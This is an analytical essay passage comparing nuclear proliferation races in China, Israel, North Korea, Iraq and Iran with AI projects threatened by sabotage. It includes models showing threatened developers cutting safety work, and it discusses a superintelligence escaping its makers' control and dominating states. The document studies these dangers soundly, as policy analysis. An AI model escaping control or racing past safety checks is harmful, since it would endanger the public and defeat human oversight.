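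The attack never came. The Soviet premier met Zhou at Beijing's airport in September, and border talks began in October. Moscow may have feared a few surviving Chinese bombs, but the prospect of a long war with a country of about 800 million people could have been enough to deter it. ThePrint notes that China later put most of its nuclear forces in tunnels and silos, then added mobile missiles and submarines, so that some would survive a first attack. China therefore still had to slowly harden its forces after its fait accompli, and it was exposed for at least five years.

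### Israel before the war of June 1967

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and much of the evidence comes from interviews and documents collected by the historian Avner Cohen. By his account, Israel had largely finished developing a device by late 1966, using plutonium from the Dimona reactor, which France had helped it build. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had not approved a test, and Israel had not yet assembled a usable weapon.

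The most likely attacker was Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said he would fight a preventive war to stop an Israeli bomb. In May 1967 Egyptian troops moved into the Sinai peninsula, and reconnaissance jets twice flew over the Dimona area. In the last days before the war, according to Cohen, Israeli engineers hastily put together a few crude nuclear devices. Itzhak Yaakov, an officer who had overseen weapons development for the Israeli military, later told Cohen of a plan to explode one on a mountain in Sinai as a warning if Israel was about to lose. Israel did not need the plan, because on 5 June its air force destroyed most of Egypt's on the ground.

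Fear clearly changed this timetable, since the engineers did in days what the government had been putting off, but it was mostly fear of losing a war. Fear for Dimona seems to have affected the timing of the war itself. A government that is afraid for its project may decide to attack whoever threatens it, and Cohen argues that the flights over the reactor added to the pressure on Eshkol to strike first. Most historians give more weight to the Egyptian army in Sinai and to Nasser's closing of the sea route to Israel's southern port.

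Egypt lost its means of bombing Dimona on the first morning of the 1967 war, and Israel's nuclear devices played no part in this. Israel had completed a weapon but kept it secret, so other countries did not face a fait accompli, as they would have if Israel had exploded one in Sinai. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an informal understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel about the bomb as long as Israel neither tested nor announced one. By 1973 Egypt and Syria had strong reasons to suspect that Israel had a bomb, but they still attacked Israeli forces in the territories Israel had captured in 1967. Historians disagree about whether the bomb was one reason the two countries kept their aims limited.

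A finished AI system would resemble Israel's nuclear devices more than China's nuclear test. Instruments on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion, but the end of a training run produces no comparable signal. The system's owner would have to demonstrate what it could do before a rival treated it as an accomplished fact, and the demonstration might show the rival what to attack or copy.

### North Korea behind its artillery

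In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war could cause about half a million American and South Korean military casualties in its first three months, and the United States and North Korea instead signed an agreement that froze the plants. So far no American president has risked an attack. North Korea has thousands of guns and rocket launchers near its border with South Korea, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres south of that border. Only some of the guns can reach the city, and analysts dispute how much harm they could do before aircraft destroyed them.

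The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the international inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. A year earlier, President George W. Bush had named North Korea and Iraq as part of an "axis of evil". After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, North Korea's government said it had learned from Iraq's fate that only a powerful deterrent could prevent an attack.

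North Korea then quickly extracted the plutonium from its spent fuel, the step that an air strike could most easily have stopped. About 8,000 fuel rods had been in storage at Yongbyon since 1994, holding enough plutonium for several bombs, and bombing could have buried them. North Korea said during 2003 that it had extracted the plutonium, and when the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, the storage pool was empty. From then on the material could be anywhere in the country, and an attack on Yongbyon would no longer keep it out of North Korea's hands. In that sense North Korea had presented the United States with a fait accompli before its first nuclear test.

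North Korea tested its first device on 9 October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The explosion yielded less than a kiloton. Technical trouble may explain part of the wait, and North Korea was negotiating with five other governments in these years. But a government that saw a test as its only protection would probably have moved faster. North Korea's threat to Seoul had made c high long before it had a bomb, so it could take its time. The United States was fighting in Iraq, and a war in Korea might have brought in China.

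The danger rose again in 2017, when North Korea was already an established nuclear power. It tested missiles that appeared able to reach the American mainland and, in September, what it called a hydrogen bomb, which most estimates put at well over 100 kilotons. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and newspapers reported that his staff were considering a limited strike. His threats cannot have started the rush, because North Korea had carried out two nuclear tests in 2016, before he took office. In November 2017 Kim Jong Un declared the nuclear force complete, and the following June he met Trump in Singapore. The new missiles may have helped bring about the meeting, but Kim also had economic reasons to talk, and South Korea's new president was working hard to arrange it.

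A weapon that could reach Seoul or Tokyo had not ended the danger, because Washington cared more about one that could reach Los Angeles. As North Korea came closer to having one, v rose for the United States before c had fully risen. Something similar could happen to an AI project if each new capability alarmed its rival more than the one before.

### Races that history does not record

China, Israel and North Korea all finished, so their cases cannot show how often such races succeed. If twelve governments race under threat and each has a one in four chance, about three will finish, and historians will write about them. Some of the others will lose a reactor to an air raid, as Iraq and Syria did. Others will give up quietly. Taiwan began a secret weapons program after China's test and eventually stopped under American pressure. Governments that stop seldom explain why or admit that they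 were racing a rival.

The surviving records are uneven as well. The American debate over attacking China became clear only when the government opened its files decades later. Zhou's letter of September 1964 appeared in 1994 in a journal of Communist Party documents, whose editors choose what to print. The party may therefore have left out evidence that Chinese leaders were afraid, or kept the passages in which Mao looks bold.

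These governments had other reasons to hurry. China wanted prestige and had lost its Soviet helpers, Israel was about to fight a war, and North Korea wanted something to bargain with. Pakistan may be a useful comparison, as a program that faced a similar threat but did not rush. India reportedly considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but never bombed it. Pakistan built up its capability in secret and did not test until May 1998, a few weeks after India did. If a quiet program could survive as well as a hurried one, the attacker's reluctance may have mattered more than the target's speed.

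## What Iraq and Iran did after their programs were attacked

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) identifies four ways governments pursue nuclear weapons: sprinting, hiding, sheltering behind a powerful ally, and hedging, which means getting ready without deciding to build. These categories help distinguish a quiet program like Pakistan's from a hurried one, and a race from the other things a government may do after an enemy damages its program. Iraq, which Israel bombed in 1981, and Iran, which has faced sabotage since at least 2010 and bombing since 2025, have both had to choose whether to race or respond in another way.

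### Sprinting, hiding, sheltering and hedging

Narang's later book sorts states by a series of questions, which *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) summarizes in a review. A state that faces no acute threat will at most be a technical hedger, building reactors and skills that it might use one day. A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to defend becomes an insurance hedger like Japan, which lets Washington know that it could build a bomb if the promise failed. Without such a promise, a threatened state's category depends on its domestic politics. If its leaders can't agree on wanting a bomb, it is a hard hedger, as Sweden and Switzerland were.

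States whose leaders agree on seeking nuclear weapons pursue them. Those too strong for anyone to stop build the weapon as fast as they can. Those that others could stop rely on a great power's protection, if one finds them useful and tolerates the program. The rest have to hide their programs.

MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports that, by Narang's count, 19 countries have tried to build nuclear weapons and 10 have succeeded. All six that sprinted got the bomb, as did Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which had a great power's protection. The other ten hid their programs, and Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, notes that only South Africa succeeded that way. These rates don't prove the countries that hid would have done better by sprinting, because in Narang's scheme a state sprints only when nobody can stop it.

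A state racing to invulnerability hurries because others might interfere, so it does not fit neatly into any of Narang's types of proliferation strategy. His sprinters hurry because no one can interfere. China was arguably both a sprinter and a racer. Narang classes it as a sprinter, a type Switzer calls untouchable, but American and Soviet officials both considered attacking its program. Narang's theory predicts that a weaker state in the same position would hide its program.

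Switzer thinks Narang's theory claims more rigour than it has. He points out that a state considers the bomb because it feels threatened, yet the theory's first question is whether it faces a threat. He also thinks a written guarantee matters less than whether the state believes its protector will keep it. Narang says his theory gets more than 85 percent of the historical cases right. Even as a rule of thumb, it is useful here because a government can change strategy, and an attack might make it do so.

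### Iraq before June 1981

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared an Israeli arsenal. The political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it then tried to buy a French reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor, known as Osirak or Osiraq, which was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon" in 1975.

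Israel estimated that the reactor could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, France about 4, Iraq's own scientists about 2, and the CIA about 1. The most sophisticated kind of bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so at these rates, making enough for a first bomb would have taken from seven or eight months to five years. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was more likely.

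All of these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq making plutonium, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the site all the time and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every few weeks. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. In the late 1970s France had developed a replacement fuel less suited to making plutonium, and by the end of 1981 it had decided to supply only that fuel.

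It is less clear whether Iraq had a weapons program at this point. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated. Two former American officials defended him.

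Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on several new Iraqi sources and concluded that no covert weapons program existed before the strike. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that the reactor was meant to teach Iraq skills it would need if it ever acquired a better reactor that was not subject to inspection. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her article's description of the effort before the strike as "both directionless and disorganized". Her account is compatible with Saddam's boast of 1975, because he wanted a bomb but had not yet organised anyone to build one.

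In Narang's terms, Iraq was somewhere between hedging and hiding. In April 1979, Israeli agents tried to slow Iraq's program by setting off explosions in France that damaged the reactor's parts before delivery. Israeli agents may also have killed three engineers working for Iraq. France repaired the damage and delivered the reactor. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had run.

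### The secret effort that followed

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been detained since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Reiter reports that Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent, and that its goal from that day was to recover from the bombing and build a weapon in secret.

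Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he argued. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins, which helped Iraq pretend it had given up its nuclear ambitions. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories, hide sources of heat, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repair.

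They did not follow this advice everywhere. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq did much of its uranium enrichment research at Tuwaitha, the complex Israel had bombed. Staff in the buildings that housed one project, which used magnets to separate the isotopes, worried that the Israelis would attack again.

People who argue that the strike backfired usually cite the program's growth, but the figures for it are uncertain. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His sources are a television interview with Hamza and Jafar's memoir, and he gives no year for the larger numbers. These figures imply that staff grew more than 17-fold and the budget 25-fold, though elsewhere Reiter gives a 15-fold increase for both. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports a tenfold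 increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who put the number at 5,000 people. The total of 7,000 probably includes technicians and support staff, since Iraq is unlikely to have had that many nuclear scientists.

The size of the increase is not well known, but none of these writers doubts that it was large. It is less clear what the increase shows about the raid's effect. Enriching uranium from scratch takes far more people and equipment than running a reactor bought from France, so some of the new money paid for a harder route. Jafar, who came to run the program, was better placed than Hamza to know its size, but as an Iraqi official he also had reason to present the bomb as an answer to Israel. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Saddam might have spent more on weapons of every kind even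 without the raid.

### How far Iraq had got by 1991

Despite its funding, the program made only fitful progress from 1981 to 1987, according to Fields, because of organisational and scientific problems. The scientists worked on enrichment by gaseous diffusion from 1982 until 1987 and then dropped it. Iraq began a secret plutonium reactor project in 1985, when France would not rebuild Osirak, but it never got past theoretical studies. Iraq later said that it had formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, according to Albright's history on exportcontrols.info, though much related work had begun earlier.

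By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Then it invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition gathered to drive it out. Iraq then began a crash program to turn reactor fuel into a bomb, the only time it clearly raced. It planned to use 12 kilograms of French uranium already fit for a weapon and another 14 kilograms that needed some further enrichment. Both stocks were under inspection, and the 1981 raid had not touched the French fuel. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, when Iraqi officials disclosed it after Hussein Kamal defected.

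Estimates of when Iraq would have had enough material, or a weapon, range over several years:

| Source of the estimate | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some United Nations inspectors | Crash program | A device as early as mid-1991 |
| Jafar | Centrifuges | Material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994 |
| Albright | Centrifuges and magnets | Material for two bombs by 1995 |
| Fields | Not specified | A weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s |

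Reiter doubts the earliest date because in spring 1991 the Iraqis had still not built the centrifuges for the crash program and had several bomb design problems to solve. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the war interrupted its program. The two accounts are consistent if "threshold" means a few years away.

After the war Iraq tried to keep its program by hiding it. According to a 1997 IAEA report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq at first tried to conceal everything. It removed the magnetic equipment from two sites and kept inspectors away from the places where it had taken the equipment. Inspectors found the equipment anyway and spent the following years dismantling the program.

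### Whether the strike bought time

Admirers of the raid think it kept Saddam from getting the bomb until his own mistakes ended the program. Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Eisenstadt argues more cautiously that the raid on Iraq, like the 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, caused a significant delay, during which unforeseeable events ended the program. In Iraq these were the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, and in Syria the civil war.

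Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 defence of the Osirak raid the best argued. Tamsett held that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult, and that Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 shows the raid worked. Reiter replies that Tamsett credited Osirak with 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times what even Israel claimed. He adds that the French would have cut off the fuel, and that unsolved problems in bomb design would have delayed a plutonium weapon too. He thinks Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

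American officials at the time also saw both effects. In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set the research back temporarily but might have increased Iraq's interest in acquiring a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983), called the setback significant and said Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed. These judgements are useful because the officials made them without hindsight.

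Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid set off a covert program where none had existed, but also pushed it onto a slower and more difficult route. This fits most of the evidence. If Iraq had no weapons program in 1981, the raid had nothing to delay, and d in the condition vd < c could even be negative, because the raid would have brought the bomb closer. Eisenstadt's defence holds only if Iraq would soon have turned to the bomb anyway. The public boast of 1975 makes that plausible, but the evidence for an order before the raid comes from Hamza.

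Her 2011 policy brief suggests that the effect may depend on how advanced a country's nuclear program is. A state with only the beginnings of a nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and stop. Syria may be an example, since it lost one reactor and is not known to have started another. A state that has mastered nuclear fuel production can recover quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders to build the bomb they had been putting off. Her example was Iran. A state partway to producing its own fuel could respond either way.

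### Sabotage in Iran, and the move to 60 percent

Eisenstadt writes that Iran had already abandoned a crash weapons program some time after 2003, once an opposition group had exposed it and the invasion of Iraq had made Iranian leaders fear they were next. Iran kept its centrifuges and became what the PIR Center's *Seeking the bomb or a bomb option*, applying Narang's theory, calls a hard hedger. Narang himself credits the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, with pushing Iran back from hiding towards hedging.

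Iran did not rush to build a bomb after the early sabotage. *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, Talbot's 2023 article in a United States Air Force journal, describes the Stuxnet malware, which damaged about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz plant and was discovered in 2010, and the killing of several scientists by 2012. Iran kept adding centrifuges, but it also negotiated, and it signed the nuclear agreement in 2015. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were certifying that Iran was complying. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits step by step.

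The next attacks therefore struck a program that was already growing. In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz wrecked above-ground buildings where workers prepared new centrifuges. On 27 November an attacker used a remote-controlled rifle to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist. Most observers blamed Israel for both attacks, though it did not claim responsibility for either.

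Parliament was already considering a bill to expand enrichment, and within a week of the killing it passed the bill over the objections of President Hassan Rouhani's government. The law required Iran to produce at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent each year, and to cut back inspections after about two months unless the other parties eased sanctions. Iran started enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. Talbot reports that by October, the new head of its nuclear organisation was claiming more than 120 kilograms, the law's quota for a full year.

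In April 2021 a bomb went off in an underground hall at Natanz, probably destroying centrifuges and presumably reducing how much the plant could produce. Iran responded two days later by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it began within the week. Uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the enrichment work that a weapon needs.

### How much of this was bargaining

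In 2021 Iran did not act like a government trying to finish a bomb before its enemies noticed. It publicly announced its decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent while its diplomats were in Vienna discussing how to revive the 2015 agreement. It first did the work in a small above-ground plant that was vulnerable to air attack and where inspectors could measure the output. Under the December law, one of the most threatening measures, the loss of inspections, would take effect only if sanctions remained. In November 2022 Iran also began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow, in response to a censure by the IAEA's board rather than an attack. For four years it went no higher than 60 percent, although inspectors found traces at 83.7 percent in early 2023.

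The growth of the stockpile also points away from sabotage as the main cause. In February 2023, after 22 months of production, Iran had about 87 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or about 4 kilograms for each month. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms, an average increase of almost 13 kilograms a month since then. If anger over the sabotage at Natanz had driven production, it should have been fastest in 2021. Better centrifuges explain part of the later increase, but Iran still had to decide to use them to make 60 percent uranium.

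Still, uranium enriched as a bargaining chip can also be used in a weapon. In those 28 months the stock grew from enough for about two bombs to enough for ten. Talbot wrote in 2023 that Iran could have made the material for five weapons within three weeks. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that building a warhead afterwards might take "just a few months". A hedger and a racer can hold the same stockpile and differ only in whether anyone has ordered a weapon to be finished.

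The sabotage of 2020 and 2021 probably determined when Iran took its nuclear steps and made them larger. The killing of Fakhrizadeh strengthened the members of parliament who wanted more enrichment against a president who wanted an agreement, and the April 2021 explosion gave the leadership a reason to respond dramatically. But the collapse of the 2015 agreement had already set the direction, and sabotage did not make Iran build a bomb. By Narang's account, a hard hedger lacks domestic agreement about the bomb, so an attack matters most when it settles that disagreement. If the sabotage settled it in Iran, the leaders hid the result until June 2025.

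### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had been in Iran almost daily until the strikes of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA withdrew them at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to the IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026.

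Iran still allowed some inspections. In September 2025 its foreign minister and Grossi agreed in Cairo on terms for new ones, and Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran let inspectors into Bushehr, its nuclear power station, and several other undamaged sites. It kept them out of the bombed sites. Also in September, European governments had the United Nations' sanctions restored, partly because Iran would not account for its uranium. In October Iran declared the 2015 agreement finished, and on 20 November it cancelled the Cairo terms, the same day the IAEA's board passed a resolution against it.

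The war that began in February 2026 hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but negotiations on the nuclear program never got going. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* reports that in June the IAEA still could not say whether Iran had suspended enrichment. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

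As of the latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, inspectors had visited almost no sites except Bushehr and could not locate the highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted material from peaceful use. Tabnak fairly points out that this does not prove diversion. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was still that the stock was near Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that satellite images show vehicles moving around the tunnels there, but not what they carried.

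Iran still uses the uranium to bargain, or at least refuses to give it up for little in return. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending any enriched material abroad. The government says it needs the stock for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. Russia offered to take the uranium to make an agreement with Washington easier, but Iran declined. President Trump, who had demanded that Iran hand over the stock, suggested on 12 November that the war could end without a deal.

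Iran's conduct since June 2025 thus resembles Iraq's in the 1980s in some ways. It has remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while arguing that it owes no full inspections as long as the United States threatens to attack. Outsiders know roughly what went into its tunnels but not what happens inside them. Iraq pretended to have no weapons program, whereas Iran may prefer its enemies to believe that it could still build a bomb, since 440 kilograms of enriched uranium that nobody can find may make them hesitate. This is closer to a hidden form of hedging than to any single one of Narang's types.

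Eisenstadt expected either a slow and careful rebuilding or "a headlong dash" after a strike, depending on whether Iran thought it would get caught. Seventeen months on, the public evidence weakly favours the slow course. Iran has neither tested nor announced a weapon, though a determined government could have finished one by now if the uranium was within reach and Milley was right about the warhead. But a second war interrupted whatever Iran was doing, the bombing may have buried the uranium, and a government can finish a weapon without saying so, as Israel did.

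### Why neither government simply hurried

In the simple model of the race, a government should finish its project if its chance of doing so before an attack, e^(−λT), is better than about one in three, where λ is the hazard of attack and T is the time needed to finish. A government that has just been attacked learns that the hazard is higher than it thought. Eight months passed between the end of the June 2025 war and the next one. One interval is very thin evidence, but if eight months is taken as the average wait, the hazard is 0.125 a month. Racing then makes sense only if it would take less than about nine months, so the choice depends on how quickly Iran could recover its uranium and enrich it undetected. If enemies are also more likely to strike a program they catch hurrying, the race would have to be even shorter.

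Iraq instead lowered the hazard by hiding its program, but its new route to a bomb was long. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had material for its first bombs in 1995, about 14 years after the raid. To have a one in three chance of lasting that long, the project needed a hazard below roughly 7.5 percent a year. Secrecy protected the work from Israel for nine years, but Iraq then lost the program in a war it had started for other reasons. A slow project is exposed for longer to conflicts that have nothing to do with it.

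Iraq and Iran both did roughly what Narang's theory predicts for states that others can stop. Neither rushed to build a bomb after being attacked. The only real rush, Iraq's in 1990, came when a much larger attack seemed close and Iraq already had usable uranium. This evidence suggests that an attack makes a government want to finish a bomb more but doesn't give it the means to finish quickly, so it may have to wait years for an opportunity. Fear did lead Iran to drop its crash program after 2003, but Iran feared an invasion that would have ended the regime, and its secret program had also just been exposed.

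The attacks delayed the programs but also left the attackers knowing less about them. French technicians were at Osirak every day before June 1981, and ten years later the extent of Iraq's program shocked the inspectors who found it. Iran went from almost daily inspections to almost none. Losing sight of a rival's work would also hurt a saboteur of AI projects, since Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on observation. A government whose data centre had been sabotaged might also hedge as Iran did, keeping its chips, engineers and models ready while putting off an intelligence recursion.

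## How much accident risk a threatened project accepts

Neither Iraq nor Iran could build a bomb fast enough to escape the next attack. A project closer to finishing might be able to, and it can save time by buying more equipment, hiring more people, or cutting safety work. For an AI project, safety work includes testing a system, studying why it behaves as it does, and fixing its faults before anyone relies on it. Each month of safety work makes an accident less likely but gives a saboteur another month to strike.

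The worst accident would be the loss of control that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect from a full-speed intelligence recursion. Other countries would bear much of the risk that a threatened government accepts.

### Race models without a saboteur

Researchers have modelled this kind of haste since at least 2013, but mostly as a contest between developers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

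A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) whenever μ is less than en. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this case and for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

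| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and in these examples so do more teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close has to match the rival's haste. This is a difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires rivals to watch one another's AI projects closely. However, they add that secrecy makes agreements between the teams harder to reach.

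In a later model, a state learns to use a new technology safely by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that gradually come to understand the technology. In each period, a state can deploy it or wait to learn more. If it deploys, it can choose a more powerful version, which improves its odds of winning but raises the chance of a disaster for both countries. A state that fully understands the technology can no longer cause a disaster.

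Stafford and colleagues find that the state in second place is often the most reckless. It waits if it is hopelessly behind or does not much mind losing. But if it is capable and dreads the leader's victory, it will cut corners on safety, and the leader may then take more risk too. They also find that a safer technology can produce a more dangerous race. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most capable version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. When that chance is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both states hold back from the riskiest versions, so the total risk from the race can be lower.

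Neither model includes sabotage, so a project loses the prize only by causing a disaster or by letting someone else reach the prize first, and a large lead is reassuring. When every team in the Armstrong model knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, and takes full precautions once the lead is big enough. A lead gives less protection against a saboteur, which doesn't need to be good at building AI. The state furthest behind may have the strongest reason to attack, and no lead over it would let the leader take full precautions without raising its risk of losing the prize.

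### Safety time as exposure time

The simple model of the race can be extended to cover accidents. As before, a government gets 0 if it stops, gains V if it finishes, and loses L if it suffers a disabling attack first. The attack hazard is λ per month. Like the simple model, this extension is an original illustration, and its numbers are not based on measurements.

Let the project need M months of work apart from safety, and let it choose to spend s further months on safety. With no safety work its chance of causing an accident is r0, and the risk falls as the work goes on:

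r = r0·e^(−s/k)

Here k is the number of months it takes to cut the risk to about 37 percent of its previous level. If k is 6, the risk halves roughly every four months. An accident costs the government C. The project escapes attack with probability p = e^(−λ(M + s)), so carrying on is worth

p[(1 − r)V − rC] − (1 − p)L = p[V + L − r(V + C)] − L

An extra month of safety work lowers r at the rate r/k, and this gains the government (r/k)(V + C) if the project survives. The same month also exposes the project to the hazard λ, and an attack would take away everything the project is worth above −L, which is V + L − r(V + C). The government should keep working on safety until the two are equal:

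(r/k)(V + C) = λ[V + L − r(V + C)]

Solving for r gives the risk it should accept:

r* = [kλ/(1 + kλ)]·[(V + L)/(V + C)]

The table assumes that r0 is 50 percent, k is 6 months and M is 8 months. An accident and an attack each cause a loss equal to half of V.

| Hazard per month (λ) | Accident risk accepted (r*) | Months of safety work | Chance of finishing before an attack | Value of carrying on |
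|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.7% | 9.2 | 0.71 | 0.45V |
| 0.05 | 23.1% | 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.11V |
| 0.10 | 37.5% | 1.7 | 0.38 | −0.15V |

When the hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the project halves its safety work and accepts more than twice the accident risk. At 0.10, it would do less than two months of safety work if it continued, but it does better to stop. The project switches to stopping at a hazard of about 0.067, where it is accepting an accident risk of about 29 percent. A threat that grows until it stops the project therefore first makes the project considerably more dangerous.

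The government gains surprisingly little by accepting this extra accident risk. If the project facing a hazard of 0.05 did the 9.2 months of safety work that suits a hazard of 0.02, its accident risk would fall from 23.1 to 10.7 percent, and the value of continuing would fall from 0.11V to 0.07V. Anyone else an accident might harm would much prefer the slower schedule, but the government has no reason to choose it unless it counts their losses in C.

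Neither r0 nor M appears in the formula. A project with more work ahead of it is quicker to give up, but if it continues, it accepts the same accident risk as one that is nearly done. A project that starts out more dangerous does more safety work and ends up at the same risk. Likewise, a project that starts out safer does less safety work, as Stafford and colleagues describe. If a discovery halves the starting risk to 25 percent, then at a hazard of 0.05 the project still accepts a risk of 23.1 percent, but reaches it after about two weeks of safety work. Because the project finishes sooner, an attack is less likely to stop it, and the chance that it ends in an accident rises from 12.3 to 15.1 percent.

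Better tools for finding and fixing faults help a threatened project more than a design that starts out somewhat safer, at least if the project is free to use the gains to move faster. If k falls from 6 to 3, so that each month of testing achieves twice as much, the project accepts a risk of 13.0 percent and still spends four months on safety.

### An accident against a defeat

The ratio (V + L)/(V + C) in the formula compares how much worse an attack is than success with how much worse an accident is. It is the same quantity as the enmity e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an attack in place of a rival's victory. In the table, an attack and an accident are equally bad, so the ratio is 1, the highest value their model allows.

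Leaders who fear an accident more should accept much less risk. If an accident costs 5V while an attack still costs half of V, the ratio drops to a quarter, and the accepted risk at a hazard of 0.05 falls from 23.1 to 5.8 percent. Reaching that level takes 13 months of safety work. If the project also needs 8 months of other work, it is exposed for too long and the government should stop. The government should continue only if less than about four months of other work remain. A government that thinks an accident would cost it nothing beyond the lost prize accepts 34.6 percent. So at the same hazard, leaders' views of how costly an accident would be can change the accepted risk about as much as the whole range of threats in the table does.

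Leaders' beliefs on this point are hard to know. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that international relations scholars have paid too little attention to losing control of AI, compared with the dangers of falling behind or starting a war. A state with a decisive advantage could dominate all the others, but a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control might dominate every state. If leaders share that view, C is much larger than L. They may instead think of an accident as an expensive industrial mishap.

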